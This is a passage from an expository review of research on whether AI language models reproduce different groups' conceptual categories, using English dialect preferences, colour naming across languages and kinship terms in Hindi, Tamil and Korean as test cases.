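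When the researchers asked for British English, the American share of GPT-4o's answers fell from 79% to 45% on formal questions and from 77% to 35% on informal ones, so the cue recovered much of the minority pattern. But three of the smallest models, with 1.6 to 7 billion parameters, barely changed. StableLM-2, for example, went from 74% to 70% on formal questions. The mixture account doesn't explain this difference between models, because it assumes that every model makes full use of the cue. All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may respond better.

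Post-training appears to strengthen models' preference for American English. Nayeem and Rafiei compared five models before and after post-training, using pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they used an American or British form. In all five, the preference for the American sentence was larger afterwards. They did not vary the post-training data, so they can't say whether its American wording was the cause.

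These results concern wording more than concepts, since "color" and "colour" are two spellings of one concept. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) compares models with survey answers, which reflect what people think more directly. BLOOM and Qwen, two older models with more multilingual training, matched the answers from WEIRD countries less closely than GPT-3.5 did. This fits the idea that training text favours some populations, but the models differ in many other ways.

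### Where the account is too simple

The formula assumes that text in a group's language expresses the group's own associations, but translation breaks this assumption. If half of the second group's text is translated from the first group's, "grass" follows "cow" there only 40% of the time, and the cued answer falls from 0.56 to 0.38. Current training sets include translated text. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes an open multilingual model, lists the FineTranslations dataset, which makes up a third of the multilingual text in one late stage of training.

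Text written by other models raises a similar problem. Wilson and colleagues report that about 40% of the pretraining text for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, was synthetic. If an earlier model wrote 40% of the text in the cow example and followed "cow" with "grass" only 10% of the time, the new model's default would drop from 0.24 to 0.18, even though people's ideas about cows had not changed.

The formula also treats the groups separately, but a model uses many of the same internal connections for all its languages. What it learns about cows from English can help it in a language with little text. This sharing can also bring English associations into that language, so that a prompt written in it recovers less of the local pattern than the formula predicts. Developers also reuse parts of each other's models. Nayeem and Rafiei found that StableLM-2, from a British company, splits the American and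 British words they tested into the same pieces as GPT-4 does. Where the two countries use different words, both models split the British word into 2.64 pieces on average and the American one into 2.27.

Outsiders often write much of the text about a group. Most of the English text about a herding community, for example, may come from anthropologists, aid workers and travellers. An English prompt that names the community gives more weight to this text, so the model may seem to have learned the community's own concepts when it is repeating outsiders' descriptions of them. A prompt in the community's own language may produce a different answer. Researchers who test only one kind of prompt can easily draw the wrong conclusion about what the model has learned.

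Finally, people leave much of what they know out of their writing. Herders have little reason to tell each other that cows eat grass, so their text may mention it less often than a children's book from a city does. Word frequencies can misrepresent even a group that writes a great deal. Other groups write very little that reaches the web. Common Crawl points to research on languages of Northeast India that are nearly absent from web-scale training data. If a group's share of the text is zero, no cue in the prompt can recover its associations, because a cue only multiplies that share.

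## Colour categories

Researchers can compare conceptual schemes unusually directly using colour, because they can show the same coloured chips to people anywhere in the world, record the names people use, and ask an AI model to name the same chips. The names vary greatly between languages, but within limits, and one mathematical theory explains much of the pattern.

### What colour vocabularies have in common

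In 1969 the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay published *Basic Color Terms*, which compared 20 languages, including Arabic, Japanese, Swahili and Tzeltal. They concentrated on "basic" colour terms. According to *Comparing Distributions of Color Words*, these had to be single words that came readily to speakers' minds. They could not name a kind of another colour, as "crimson" does, or apply to only a few things, as "blonde" does. English has 11 basic terms: black, white, red, green, yellow, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and grey.

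Berlin and Kay reported that the borders between colour terms are similar in different languages, and that languages add terms in a partly fixed order. A language with two terms separates dark and cool colours from light and warm ones. A term for red comes next, followed by green and yellow, then blue, then brown. Purple, pink, orange and grey come last.

Most of this evidence came from written languages of industrialised societies, so the similarities might have spread along with industry. *World Color Survey*, by Kay and Cook, describes a much larger study that began in 1976 to test the proposal on 110 unwritten languages. According to *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*, an average of 24 speakers of each language named 330 colour chips one at a time. The chips covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten shades from black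 through grey to white. Each coloured chip was as saturated as possible, so the survey provides little evidence about how people name pale or greyish colours.

Universalists hold that all languages draw on one shared set of colour categories, while relativists hold that each language divides the colours in its own, essentially arbitrary way. Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, trace the revival of this dispute to studies of nonindustrialised societies. One such society speaks Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* describes experiments in which people saw a colour briefly and then had to pick it out from a pair. English speakers did better when the two colours fell on opposite sides of the English border between green and blue. Berinmo speakers did better when the colours fell on opposite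 sides of a border in their own language, but not when they fell on opposite sides of an English one.

Some languages may not have names for all the colours. Levinson argues this in *Yeli Dnye and the Theory of Basic Color Terms*, using evidence from Yeli Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea. In *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016) found that the Hadza of Tanzania left many colour chips unnamed and agreed little with each other about the rest, although the familiar categories emerged faintly when the researchers pooled their answers.

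Statistical analyses of the World Color Survey nevertheless support some universal constraints, according to *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming*. The two sets of findings are compatible if the constraints limit how a language can divide the colours but do not determine which division it uses.

### The two Russian blues

Russian has no single basic word for blue, so speakers must choose between *siniy* for darker blues and *goluboy* for lighter ones. Children learn both words early. *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* (Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes, 2020) lists Italian, Greek, Turkish, Japanese and Thai among the other languages with two basic words for blue.

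When asked, English speakers can distinguish dark blue (*siniy*) from light blue (*goluboy*) much as Russian speakers do. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, had Russian speakers sort 20 blues into *siniy* and *goluboy*, and English speakers sort them into dark and light. The average border fell at almost the same point in both groups, 8.7 and 8.6 on the scale of 20. But Russian speakers must choose between the two words whenever they describe something as blue, while English speakers can just say "blue".

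Winawer and colleagues also tested whether the two words affect how quickly people tell blues apart. Participants saw one square above two others and picked the lower square that matched the top one. When the two lower squares were similar blues from opposite sides of the border, Russian speakers took 1,164 milliseconds on average, compared with 1,288 when both came from the same side. The advantage disappeared while they silently rehearsed a string of digits but remained while they held a spatial pattern in mind, which suggests they were using the words during the task. English speakers showed no such advantage.

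Martinovic and colleagues repeated the task with more trials and did not find the effect, although Russian speakers were faster at the border between *goluboy* and green. They point out that dark blues are hard to tell apart on a light background, which could have slowed the same-side trials in the earlier study. This does not obviously explain why rehearsing digits made a difference. Their first experiment is not conclusive either, because it had only 17 Russian speakers, all students in Scotland who had learned a second language as small children. There is solid evidence that Russian speakers name blues differently, but only mixed evidence that the words change how they see them.

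### The information bottleneck

In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) propose that colour vocabularies are compromises between simplicity and precision. They imagine a speaker who has a mental representation (M) of a colour in the world (U) and describes it with a single word (W), from which a listener must work out the colour. The representation is slightly blurred because people cannot tell very similar colours apart with certainty.

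The complexity of a vocabulary is the mutual information between representations and words:

I(M;W) = Σ p(m) q(w|m) log₂ [q(w|m) / q(w)].

Here p(m) is how often the speaker has representation m in mind, q(w|m) is the probability that the speaker uses word w for it, and q(w) is how often the speaker uses w overall. Suppose there are four equally likely colours and the speaker always uses the same word for a given colour. If two words cover two colours each, q(w|m) is 1 for the word used and q(w) is 1/2, so the complexity is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. With a different word for each colour, q(w) is 1/4 and the complexity is 2 bits.

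The accuracy of the vocabulary, I(W;U), is how much the word tells the listener about the colour. An efficient vocabulary makes this quantity as small as possible:

I(M;W) − βI(W;U),

where β is the weight on accuracy. A word carries information about the colour only by way of the speaker's representation, so accuracy can never exceed complexity. If β is 1 or less, no vocabulary can therefore score below zero, and a language might as well have one word for everything, which scores exactly zero.

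When β is higher, the best vocabulary, which is the one with the lowest score, depends on how the colours are related. Suppose the four colours are light blue, dark blue, light green and dark green, and the speaker's representation of each gives a probability of 80% to the right colour and 20% to the other shade of the same hue.

| Words for | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Score, β = 2 | Score, β = 5 |
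|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four colours together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| blue; green | 1 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| light; dark | 1 | 0.28 | 0.44 | −0.39 |
| light blue; dark blue; green | 1.5 | 1.14 | −0.78 | −4.20 |
| blue; light green; dark green | 1.5 | 1.14 | −0.78 | −4.20 |
| each colour separately | 2 | 1.28 | −0.56 | −4.39 |

A vocabulary of "light" and "dark" is as complex as one of "blue" and "green" but gives the listener far less information, because it groups colours that nobody confuses and separates colours that people do confuse. Efficiency therefore rules out many vocabularies, but it leaves more than one. With β at 2, the best vocabulary in the table has two words, and with β at 5 it has four. The two vocabularies with three words tie at every value of β, although one splits blue, as Russian does, and the other splits green. Real colours are less symmetrical than these, so exact ties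 are unlikely, but a language can also depart slightly from the best vocabulary and lose little efficiency.

Zaslavsky and colleagues applied the theory to the 110 languages of the World Color Survey and to American English. For each language, they looked for the β at which it came closest to the best possible score. All the languages lay near the theoretical limit. For languages held out when fitting the model, the average shortfall was 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an earlier theory that measured complexity by the number of common colour terms. The best artificial vocabularies also resembled the real ones, and small changes in β could turn one kind into another. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) reports that as β rises, categories split in an order that roughly matches Berlin and Kay's.

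The theory also depends on p(m), how often people want to talk about each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated this from the naming data and used one average for all languages, while acknowledging that needs may differ. If two communities talk about some colours more or less often than each other, their most efficient vocabularies could differ even at the same β. A later replication, *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, confirmed that the surveyed languages lie along the limit, but mostly towards its simpler end.

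Neural networks can develop efficient colour names without human eyes or brains. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play a game in which one had to communicate a colour to another. The resulting vocabularies balanced complexity and accuracy much as human languages do. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) got the clearest match to human systems when networks both communicated and learned from earlier networks. An AI model that names colours efficiently may therefore be shaped by the same general pressure as human languages, without having learned any particular group's categories.

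### GPT-4 in English and Russian

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now several generations old. They presented each of the 330 chips as a hex code, the six-character code that web designers use for colours, and asked the model to choose one of 15 colour names. They ran the test in English and in Russian. They also gave the task to 103 British and 51 Russian participants, all of whom had grown up with one language.

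The researchers compared people and models with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two naming systems agree on which pairs of chips share a name. A score of 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-4 scored 0.59 in English and 0.54 in Russian, higher than the two older models. Data from an earlier laboratory study of English speakers scored 0.73 to 0.75 against the British participants, so the two groups of English speakers agreed with each other more than GPT-4 agreed with people.

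GPT-4 separated the two Russian blues and the two Russian purples. The table gives the number of chips for which each term was the most common answer.

| Term | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| *siniy* (dark blue) | 29 | 18 |
| *goluboy* (light blue) | 26 | 33 |
| *fioletovyy* (violet) | 32 | 27 |
| *lilovyy* (lilac) | 18 | 20 |
| "turquoise", in English | 15 | 46 |

The model used both Russian words for blue, but it applied *goluboy* (light blue) to more of the range than Russian speakers do. A test that only checked whether it used both words would have missed this difference.

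The hex codes were the same in both languages, so the language of the prompt must have changed the answers. This fits the mixture account of training text, in which a prompt in a given language gives more weight to what speakers of that language wrote. But Russian is an easy case, because there is a lot of Russian text online. Marjieh and colleagues note that it is not yet known whether the result holds for underrepresented languages.

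They offer two explanations for the change. Russian might alter how the model represents the colours, or the model might have one representation of colour and attach Russian and English names to it differently. Naming data cannot show which is right. A simulation in *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* shows that the first is at least possible. In a network that learned Russian-style labels, an average of 29.1 artificial neurons responded to only one shade of blue, compared with 26.4 in a network that learned without labels. The number that responded to both shades of green, which had a single label, rose from 6.1 to 15.8. However, this network was built to imitate parts of the brain, and a large language model may work differently.

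GPT-4's colour names also depended on how the colours were written. It did worse when the researchers replaced hex codes with coordinates in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look about equally different to people. The same change did little harm to its ratings of how similar two colours are. Marjieh and colleagues suspect that the model learned its colour names largely from web pages, where hex codes are very common. A model can therefore agree with people about which colours are alike but name them differently.

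### Vision-language models in ten languages

Models that accept pictures can be shown the colours directly. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025) tested six fairly small ones (7 to 9 billion parameters). On 111 chips that are typical examples of their colours, the models gave the human name 83% to 100% of the time. On all 330 chips, they agreed with two computational models of human naming only 64% to 83% of the time. Easy cases raise the score here, as the jellyfish did in the earlier example of four animals.

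The researchers then showed the models 957 colours and let them answer freely in English and nine other languages. For each language, they listed the terms that every model used.

| Language | Terms used by every model |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 22 |
| English | 21 |
| Spanish | 13 |
| German | 9 |
| Russian | 8 |
| Italian, Portuguese | 7 each |
| French, Japanese, Korean | 6 each |

Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute the differences to unequal amounts of training data. They point out that Spanish has about twice as many shared terms as Italian, Portuguese or French, although all four languages are closely related. Training data is a plausible explanation, but the counts don't measure how many colours a model can tell apart in a language. The French list has no word for green, although the models mentioned green more often than any other colour in French. A single model can remove a common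 word from the list if it handles the language badly or usually adds "light" or "dark" to the word. The researchers acknowledge that the counts depend on which models they include.

The counts also measure agreement between models, which doesn't guarantee agreement with speakers. The Italian list includes *azzurro*, the lighter of the two Italian blues, but not *blu*. To find out whether the models divide blue as Italians do, researchers would have to compare the models' answers with Italian speakers' answers for each colour, as Marjieh and colleagues did for Russian.

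The study also suggests that vision is only part of the problem, and that a model's language component affects how it names colours. Gomez-Villa and colleagues compared four versions of one model, InternVL, with the same visual component but language components of different sizes. The 21 shared English terms made up 73% of answers in the smallest version, 60% in the version with 8 billion parameters and 79% in the largest.

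### How 39 models name colours in English

The most thorough study of colour categories in language models is Imel and Zaslavsky's *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (2026). It covers 39 models from six families, from the early GPT-2 to Gemini 2.0. Their disclosed sizes range from 0.2 to 70 billion parameters. Each model named the 330 chips using the 11 basic English colour terms plus peach, lavender and maroon. Most of the tests gave each colour as amounts of red, green and blue, such as [0.28, 0.13, 0.27]. Models that accept images also received images of coloured squares.

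Imel and Zaslavsky measured how far a model's naming system fell short of the information-bottleneck limit and, separately, how closely it matched the system of American English speakers. This lets them identify a model whose categories are reasonable but differ from those of English speakers.

No model matched English perfectly, though Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close. Many others had simpler systems than English speakers do, and some had no coherent categories. All these models had learned from large amounts of English text, so training on plenty of text from a population does not guarantee that a model will reproduce that population's categories.

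Larger models generally did better, and so did models with instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. One exception was Llama 3.3, which matched English poorly despite having 70 billion parameters and instruction tuning. The researchers also followed one model, Olmo 2 32B, through its training. Its match with English improved only slightly over the long first stage, then jumped within 1,000 steps of a second stage whose data included instructions, carefully selected text and academic writing. Because the data was mixed, the jump does not prove that instructions were the cause, but it suggests that much of the match comes from a fairly small amount of data late in training.

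Pictures improved the match for some smaller models, but they did not help the larger ones and sometimes made their match worse. As in the earlier test of GPT-4, even the best models did badly with CIELAB coordinates, whereas a person shown a colour chip does not need to know which coordinate system was used to produce it.

Two of the models that failed to match English, Olmo 2 32B and the image-reading Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, had categories that resembled those of Mayoruna, a language of the Amazon. They are very unlikely to have learned these from Mayoruna speakers, whose language hardly appears online. A model that makes only a few broad distinctions may arrive at a similar division on its own. Some resemblance is also fairly easy to find among 110 languages, and Imel and Zaslavsky base this one on how the colour maps look. They take the resemblance as a sign that models can have human-like categories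 without having English ones. It also shows that a model can resemble a population it has learned almost nothing from.

### Iterated learning

A model might do well on the English test because it has memorised which names go with which colour codes. To test whether models also tend towards efficient categories on their own, Imel and Zaslavsky used iterated learning, in which each learner sees a few of the previous learner's answers and has to guess the rest. Over many rounds, the language drifts towards the learners' own biases.

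They modelled the test on a 2013 experiment with people by Jing Xu, Mike Dowman and Thomas Griffiths. In that experiment, 20 chains of participants, each up to 13 generations long, learned between two and six invented colour words. Each chain began with a random assignment of words to colours, but the vocabularies gradually became more regular and came to resemble those in the World Color Survey.

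Imel and Zaslavsky did the same with four of the models that had done best in English: Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each generation went as follows:

1. The model received six examples per word, such as three numbers with the label "Tovo". The prompt called the numbers "features" and did not mention colour.
2. The model labelled all 330 chips, one at a time.
3. The researchers drew a new random set of examples from these answers and used them to start the next generation.

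In all four models, the random vocabularies became more efficient and more like human ones, mostly within about four generations. But only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the full range of complexity found in human languages. The other three ended up with simple vocabularies, even when they started with 14 words. Starting with 14 words required a model to use 84 examples at once, and when the researchers checked, only Gemini sometimes labelled at least 80% of those examples correctly. In four smaller models, 19 of the 20 chains collapsed into one word covering all colours. These differences probably reflect how well the models learn from examples in a prompt, and newer models may well do better.

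Several checks suggest that Gemini's result is more than a by-product of the method. When the researchers shifted the borders of its final vocabularies around the colour wheel, without changing the sizes and shapes of the categories, the vocabularies became less efficient and less like human languages. This test was less conclusive for the other three models. Gemini also did better with 14 words than a simple program that gave each chip the label of the nearest example, whereas the other models matched human languages less closely than that program did.

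Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a human-like bias towards efficiency and do not merely imitate their training data. The evidence for the bias is stronger than the evidence against mere imitation. Colours are often written as three numbers between 0 and 1, so a capable model may recognise such numbers as a colour without being told. The researchers' own follow-up makes this more likely. They gave Gemini circles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them. It did poorly when the circles were described with numbers, and developed orderly categories only when it saw pictures. They suggest that the web contains plenty of text that gives colour numbers a meaning, but little that does so for the circle numbers. If so, what Gemini learned from people about colour may also have shaped its invented vocabularies. Imel and Zaslavsky leave open where the bias comes from.

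### One pressure, many vocabularies

This bias can lead to different sets of categories, even if models and people share it. Chains run on the same Gemini model ended with different categories, depending on how many words they started with and how those words were randomly assigned. In the published examples, the final vocabulary was closest to Ejagam, a language of Nigeria and Cameroon, when Gemini had two words, to Mayoruna when it had four, and to Chiquitano, a language of Bolivia, when it had 14.

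The theory of iterated learning predicts this variety. If all the learners follow Bayes' rule and have the same prior expectations, a long chain of them eventually produces each possible vocabulary in proportion to its probability under those expectations. The chain will therefore produce many different vocabularies unless the expectations strongly favour one. Most of the 110 human languages surveyed are efficient but few are alike, which suggests that people's expectations do not strongly favour a single vocabulary.

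For this reason, researchers cannot tell from a high efficiency score whose colour categories a model has. They cannot tell from the iterated-learning experiment's measure of resemblance to human languages either, because it averages over all the languages in the survey. A vocabulary could score well by being moderately similar to many languages without matching any one. To know whether a model will distinguish *siniy* from *goluboy* where a Russian speaker would, researchers have to test it in Russian and compare its answers with those of Russian speakers.

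## Kinship terms

Languages group relatives in very different ways, even though relatives are separate people and a man either is or isn't your father's elder brother. Colours shade into one another, so languages can put the borders between them in slightly different places. Kinship is a useful test for AI models because native speakers can usually say whether a model has used the right word, though it is harder to tell why a model has used the wrong one.

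### How languages group relatives

English speakers divide siblings by gender, into brothers and sisters. Indonesian speakers divide them by age, with *kakak* for an older sibling and *adik* for a younger one. Hindi speakers make both distinctions. Many languages also distinguish the mother's relatives from the father's. Northern Sami, for example, has *eanu* for a mother's brother, *eahki* for a father's elder brother and *čeahci* for a father's younger brother.

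Some languages also have specific terms for relatives by marriage. A Bulgarian woman's *dever* is her husband's brother, and a Turkish man's *bacanak* is his wife's sister's husband. The right word can also depend on the speaker's sex. A Korean man calls his elder brother *hyung*, while a Korean woman calls hers *oppa*.

Some kinship systems use the same term for relatives of different generations. In Omaha systems, a mother's brother and his son share a term, so an "uncle" can be younger than his nephew. Levinson (2012) reports in *Kinship and Human Thought* that in 1860 the anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan heard a man of the Iowa people describe a small boy as "uncle".

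In *Efficient communication drives the semantic structure of kinship terminology* (2025), Hallam, Kirby and colleagues measured which distinctions between relatives matter most in 1,229 languages. They assumed that similar relatives tend to have similar words, as "grandmother" and "grandfather" do in English, and looked for the features that best predicted this similarity in each language. Generation mattered in every language. The next most important features were the relative's gender, whether the relative is a direct ancestor or descendant, and the gender of the connecting relative, which separates the mother's side from the father's. Relative age and the speaker's gender mattered least.

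Hallam and colleagues suggest that some distinctions are easier to learn, but that a community will keep a difficult one if it is useful. Navajo people, for example, inherit through women, and their language makes its finest distinctions among relatives connected through women.

### What "uncle" leaves out

English "uncle" covers five Hindi terms: *tau* (father's elder brother), *chacha* (father's younger brother), *mama* (mother's brother), *phupha* (father's sister's husband) and *mausa* (mother's sister's husband). If all five are equally likely, a speaker who says only "uncle" leaves out log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information that a Hindi speaker would give. The loss is smaller if some kinds of uncle come up more often than others. For example, it is 2 bits if half of all mentions are of a *chacha* and the other four kinds are equally common.

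Hindi also uses one word for some relatives that other languages distinguish. *Mama* covers a mother's elder and younger brothers, for whom Myene, a language of Gabon, has separate words. As with the two Russian blues, English speakers can still make a distinction for which they have no single word, for example by saying "my father's elder brother".

### Why most possible systems never occur

In *Kinship categories across languages reflect general communicative principles*, Kemp and Regier (2012) argue that kinship systems come close to the best possible balance between simplicity and informativeness. According to Levinson, they compared 487 real systems with about 10⁵⁵ possible ways of classifying 56 relatives. The real systems all fell in a tiny part of the space of possibilities.

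*On the Optimality of Discrete Object Naming* (Le, Lindeman and Alhama, 2025) explains the two measures, complexity and informativeness. A system's complexity is the smallest number of rules needed to define all its terms from basic notions such as parent, older and female. Its informativeness depends on how well a listener can work out which relative the speaker means, with more weight on relatives people mention often.

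For example, a language with two words for the four grandparents, each covering two people, could divide them in three ways. Science News' *Family labels framed similarly across cultures* reports that only two of these occur in any documented language.

| First word | Second word | Information left out | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| mother's mother, father's mother | mother's father, father's father | 1 bit | English |
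| mother's mother, mother's father | father's mother, father's father | 1 bit | Abelom (New Guinea) |
| mother's father, father's mother | mother's mother, father's father | 1 bit | no documented language |

If people mention all four grandparents equally often, the three systems are equally informative. But an English speaker needs to know only the grandparent's gender to choose a term, and an Abelom speaker only the side of the family. In the third system, a speaker would have to know whether the grandparent and the connecting parent have the same gender. Its terms are therefore harder to define, though they give the listener no more information.

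(Kemp and Regier measured complexity differently from the information-bottleneck studies of colour. Le and colleagues point out that people confuse similar blues but rarely confuse two members of their family, and without such confusion the bottleneck's trade-off disappears.)

Levinson doubts that efficiency is the whole explanation. Many systems may be alike because they descend from the same ancient ones, so the 487 systems cannot be counted as independent evidence. Social organisation also matters. Omaha systems, for example, tend to occur in societies where clan membership passes through the father. Le and colleagues also criticise the assumption that the need to talk about a given relative is the same everywhere. They estimated this need separately for English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese by counting phrases such as "my mother" in each language.

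Some experimental evidence supports the two pressures. *Simple kinship systems are more learnable* found that people learned invented kinship terms more easily when the system was simpler, and that their mistakes tended to make it even simpler and less informative. The pressure to be informative must therefore come from something other than learning, such as the need to be understood.

As with colour, many different systems are efficient, so a model has to learn the Hindi one from people who use it.

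### Lexical gaps

A language has a lexical gap when it has no single word for a concept that another language names. *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues, 2022) introduces a database of 198 kinship concepts in 699 languages, with 37,370 gaps and 1,911 words. The paper counts a fixed phrase such as "little brother" as a word, but not a free combination such as "father's elder brother".

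The number of gaps is large partly because the list includes every distinction the researchers found in any of their sources. By their figures, English has 154 gaps and Hindi has 140. The number of words is small because the main source, an anthropological survey of 566 languages, records which distinctions each language makes but not the words themselves. The researchers inferred other gaps from Wiktionary, and speakers of ten languages confirmed nearly all the inferred gaps they checked.

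Gaps in kinship vocabulary cause translation errors. Khishigsuren and colleagues found that leading systems translated "My brother is younger than me" into Japanese as "My elder brother is younger than me". Japanese has separate words for elder and younger brothers, so the systems had to choose between them, and they chose the wrong one even though the English sentence described the brother as younger.

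Speakers of one language can also have different sets of terms. *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects* (Khalilia, Bella and colleagues, 2023) found that Algerian Arabic has a word for a younger brother, *maazoozi*, with no equivalent in Gulf Arabic. In Bangladesh, some terms differ between Muslim and Hindu families. *BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) told 12 models to follow Bangladeshi practice. When the models confused the two sets, they mostly used Muslim terms for Hindu families. Since most Bangladeshis are Muslim, the models seem to default to the local majority, a tendency that could not have come from English.

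### Birthday greetings and wedding invitations

Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, tested whether models can use the right kinship term in a message. They prompted five openly available models in English to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil or Korean to 25 kinds of relative. Some prompts said only "my uncle", while others specified the relationship, such as "my father's elder brother". The models wrote 4,500 messages, and the table covers the 2,310 that answered a fully specified prompt. The last three columns show how many percentage points better each model did on the father's side than on the mother's, averaged over five matched pairs of relatives.

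| Model | Right term | Hindi | Korean | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 72.29% | +3.3 | 0.0 | +6.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 48.70% | +13.3 | +10.0 | +10.0 |
| Sarvam-M | 40.48% | +43.3 | +16.7 | +23.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35.06% | +90.0 | −6.7 | +30.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.24% | +66.7 | 0.0 | −16.7 |

Two of the models also took a multiple-choice test on the same relationships. GPT-OSS-120B picked the right term from four options 90.67% of the time, but used it in only 36% of the corresponding messages. Llama-3.3-70B picked it 77.92% of the time and used it in 24.24% of messages. Random guessing explains little of this gap. Correcting for it lowers GPT-OSS-120B's test score only to about 88%.

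Tamil is a control for the comparison between the two sides of the family. In the researchers' answer key, both grandfathers are *thaatha*, both grandmothers are *paatti*, and a brother's children have the same terms as a sister's. The expected word is therefore the same on both sides in four of the five pairs, so a difference in scores on those pairs cannot come from a preference for the father's-side word. The models still did 9.2 points better on the father's side in these pairs, which gives a rough idea of how large a gap chance and the scoring method can produce.

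The average advantage in Hindi was 43.3 points, far larger than in the control. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, called a mother's mother *dadi* (father's mother) instead of *nani*. But GLM-5.1 showed almost no advantage, and Kimi-K2.6's was about as large in Tamil as in Hindi.

The Tamil control may also be weaker than it looks. *Kinship Data Benchmark for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) describes Dravidian kinship systems, the type traditionally associated with Tamil, as separating "parallel" relatives from "cross" relatives. In such a system, a man would normally use different words for his brother's son and his sister's son, but the answer key has one word for both. Two native speakers approved the key, so usage may have changed, but the grandparents are a safer comparison. For them, the father's-side advantage was 13.3 and 23.3 points in Tamil, against 43.3 and 50 in Hindi. The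 Hindi effect is still larger, but the gap is smaller than in the overall averages.

### What a missing word shows

The models may make these errors because they have the English concept of a grandmother, which covers both the father's mother and the mother's mother. A model that attaches *dadi* to this concept will use the word for both. But a model could also distinguish the two and still write *dadi* because it is the more common word. Or it could give the right word and be marked wrong for some other reason.

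Llama-3.3-70B scored zero in Korean because it wrote none of its 162 Korean messages in Korean script, although it had picked the right Korean term every time in the multiple-choice test. Without Korean, its score rises from 24% to 37%. Script does not explain GPT-OSS-120B's errors, because all its failed messages contained the right script.

The scoring program counted a message as correct if it contained a word from a fixed list, so it could reject correct regional or inflected forms. It also accepted matches inside longer words. The Korean word for a mother's mother, *oe-halmeoni*, contains the word for a father's mother, *halmeoni*. A model that confused the two could therefore be marked correct for the father's mother but not for the mother's mother, which may explain part of the father's-side advantage for Korean grandmothers.

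Of the 1,290 specified messages that failed, 52% contained a different kinship term from the list, 27% were in the right script but contained no listed term, and 20% had no text in the right script. So about half the failures may be cases where the model chose the wrong word. Even this is uncertain, because a greeting to an uncle can naturally mention an aunt, and nearly a third of the successful messages also contained an additional term.

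Models can also be better at choosing a term than producing one when everything is in English. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) gave models family puzzles in which invented words stood for relations such as "is a parent of", with their meanings explained. Gemma 4 31B got 56.4% right when it had to produce the English answer itself, and 91.6% when the prompt listed the 15 possible answers. Such a gap alone therefore doesn't show that English has shaped a model's concept.

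The multiple-choice scores do not rule out a concept shaped by English either. Pardasani and Singh drew the wrong options from their whole list of terms, so a model often did not have to choose between close alternatives such as *dadi* and *nani*. Sijan and colleagues set a harder test of 345 puzzles written entirely in Bangla, with wrong options designed to catch confusion over generation or side of the family. Scores ranged from 31.88% for Llama 3 8B to 92.46% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best model must have been able to distinguish the two sides of the family. A low score is harder to interpret, because a model can have learned the terms and still make reasoning errors in the puzzle.

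Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual in Name Only?*, nevertheless attribute such errors to English-based meanings. They examined 93 Urdu stories by GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 and found many wrong kinship terms, including a paternal term for a maternal grandmother. That error fits their explanation, but some of their other examples don't. In one story a wife calls her husband *beta* ("son"), which English would not encourage. They also mark *bhanja* as wrong when a man uses it for his sister's son, although they define the word as a sister's son.

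Sun and Kazakov offer somewhat better evidence that models default to familiar categories. They explained family relationships in English and asked six models to apply the rules of seven kinship systems. Accuracy averaged 90% when a rule agreed with biology and 66% when it conflicted, for example by counting a mother's sister as a mother. But the models did as well with Sudanese systems, which give every relative a separate term, as with the type English uses. The models seem to have had trouble with reclassifying relatives rather than with departures from English in general.

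### Testing the concept separately from the word

Researchers could improve the message test by accepting terms written in Roman letters and by offering models a direct choice between *dadi* and *nani*. They could also give a model the right term and ask it to write the message, as Pardasani and Singh suggest. If the model still failed, the problem would be writing the message rather than finding the word.

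Researchers could examine the concepts by asking Hindi and English speakers to choose the two most similar relatives from each set of three. Twelve relatives form 220 such triplets, few enough to test them all. Models would do the same task in both languages, answering with a single letter so that spelling and script don't affect the results. A model whose concepts follow English kinship categories should match English speakers better than Hindi speakers, even when it answers in Hindi. If a model matched Hindi speakers but still wrote *dadi* for both grandmothers, the error would probably come from its choice of words.

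Researchers would have to collect the human answers first. Hindi speakers might judge a *chacha* and a *mama* to be as alike as English speakers judge two uncles to be, since both are men of their parents' generation. If so, the test could not distinguish between the two explanations.

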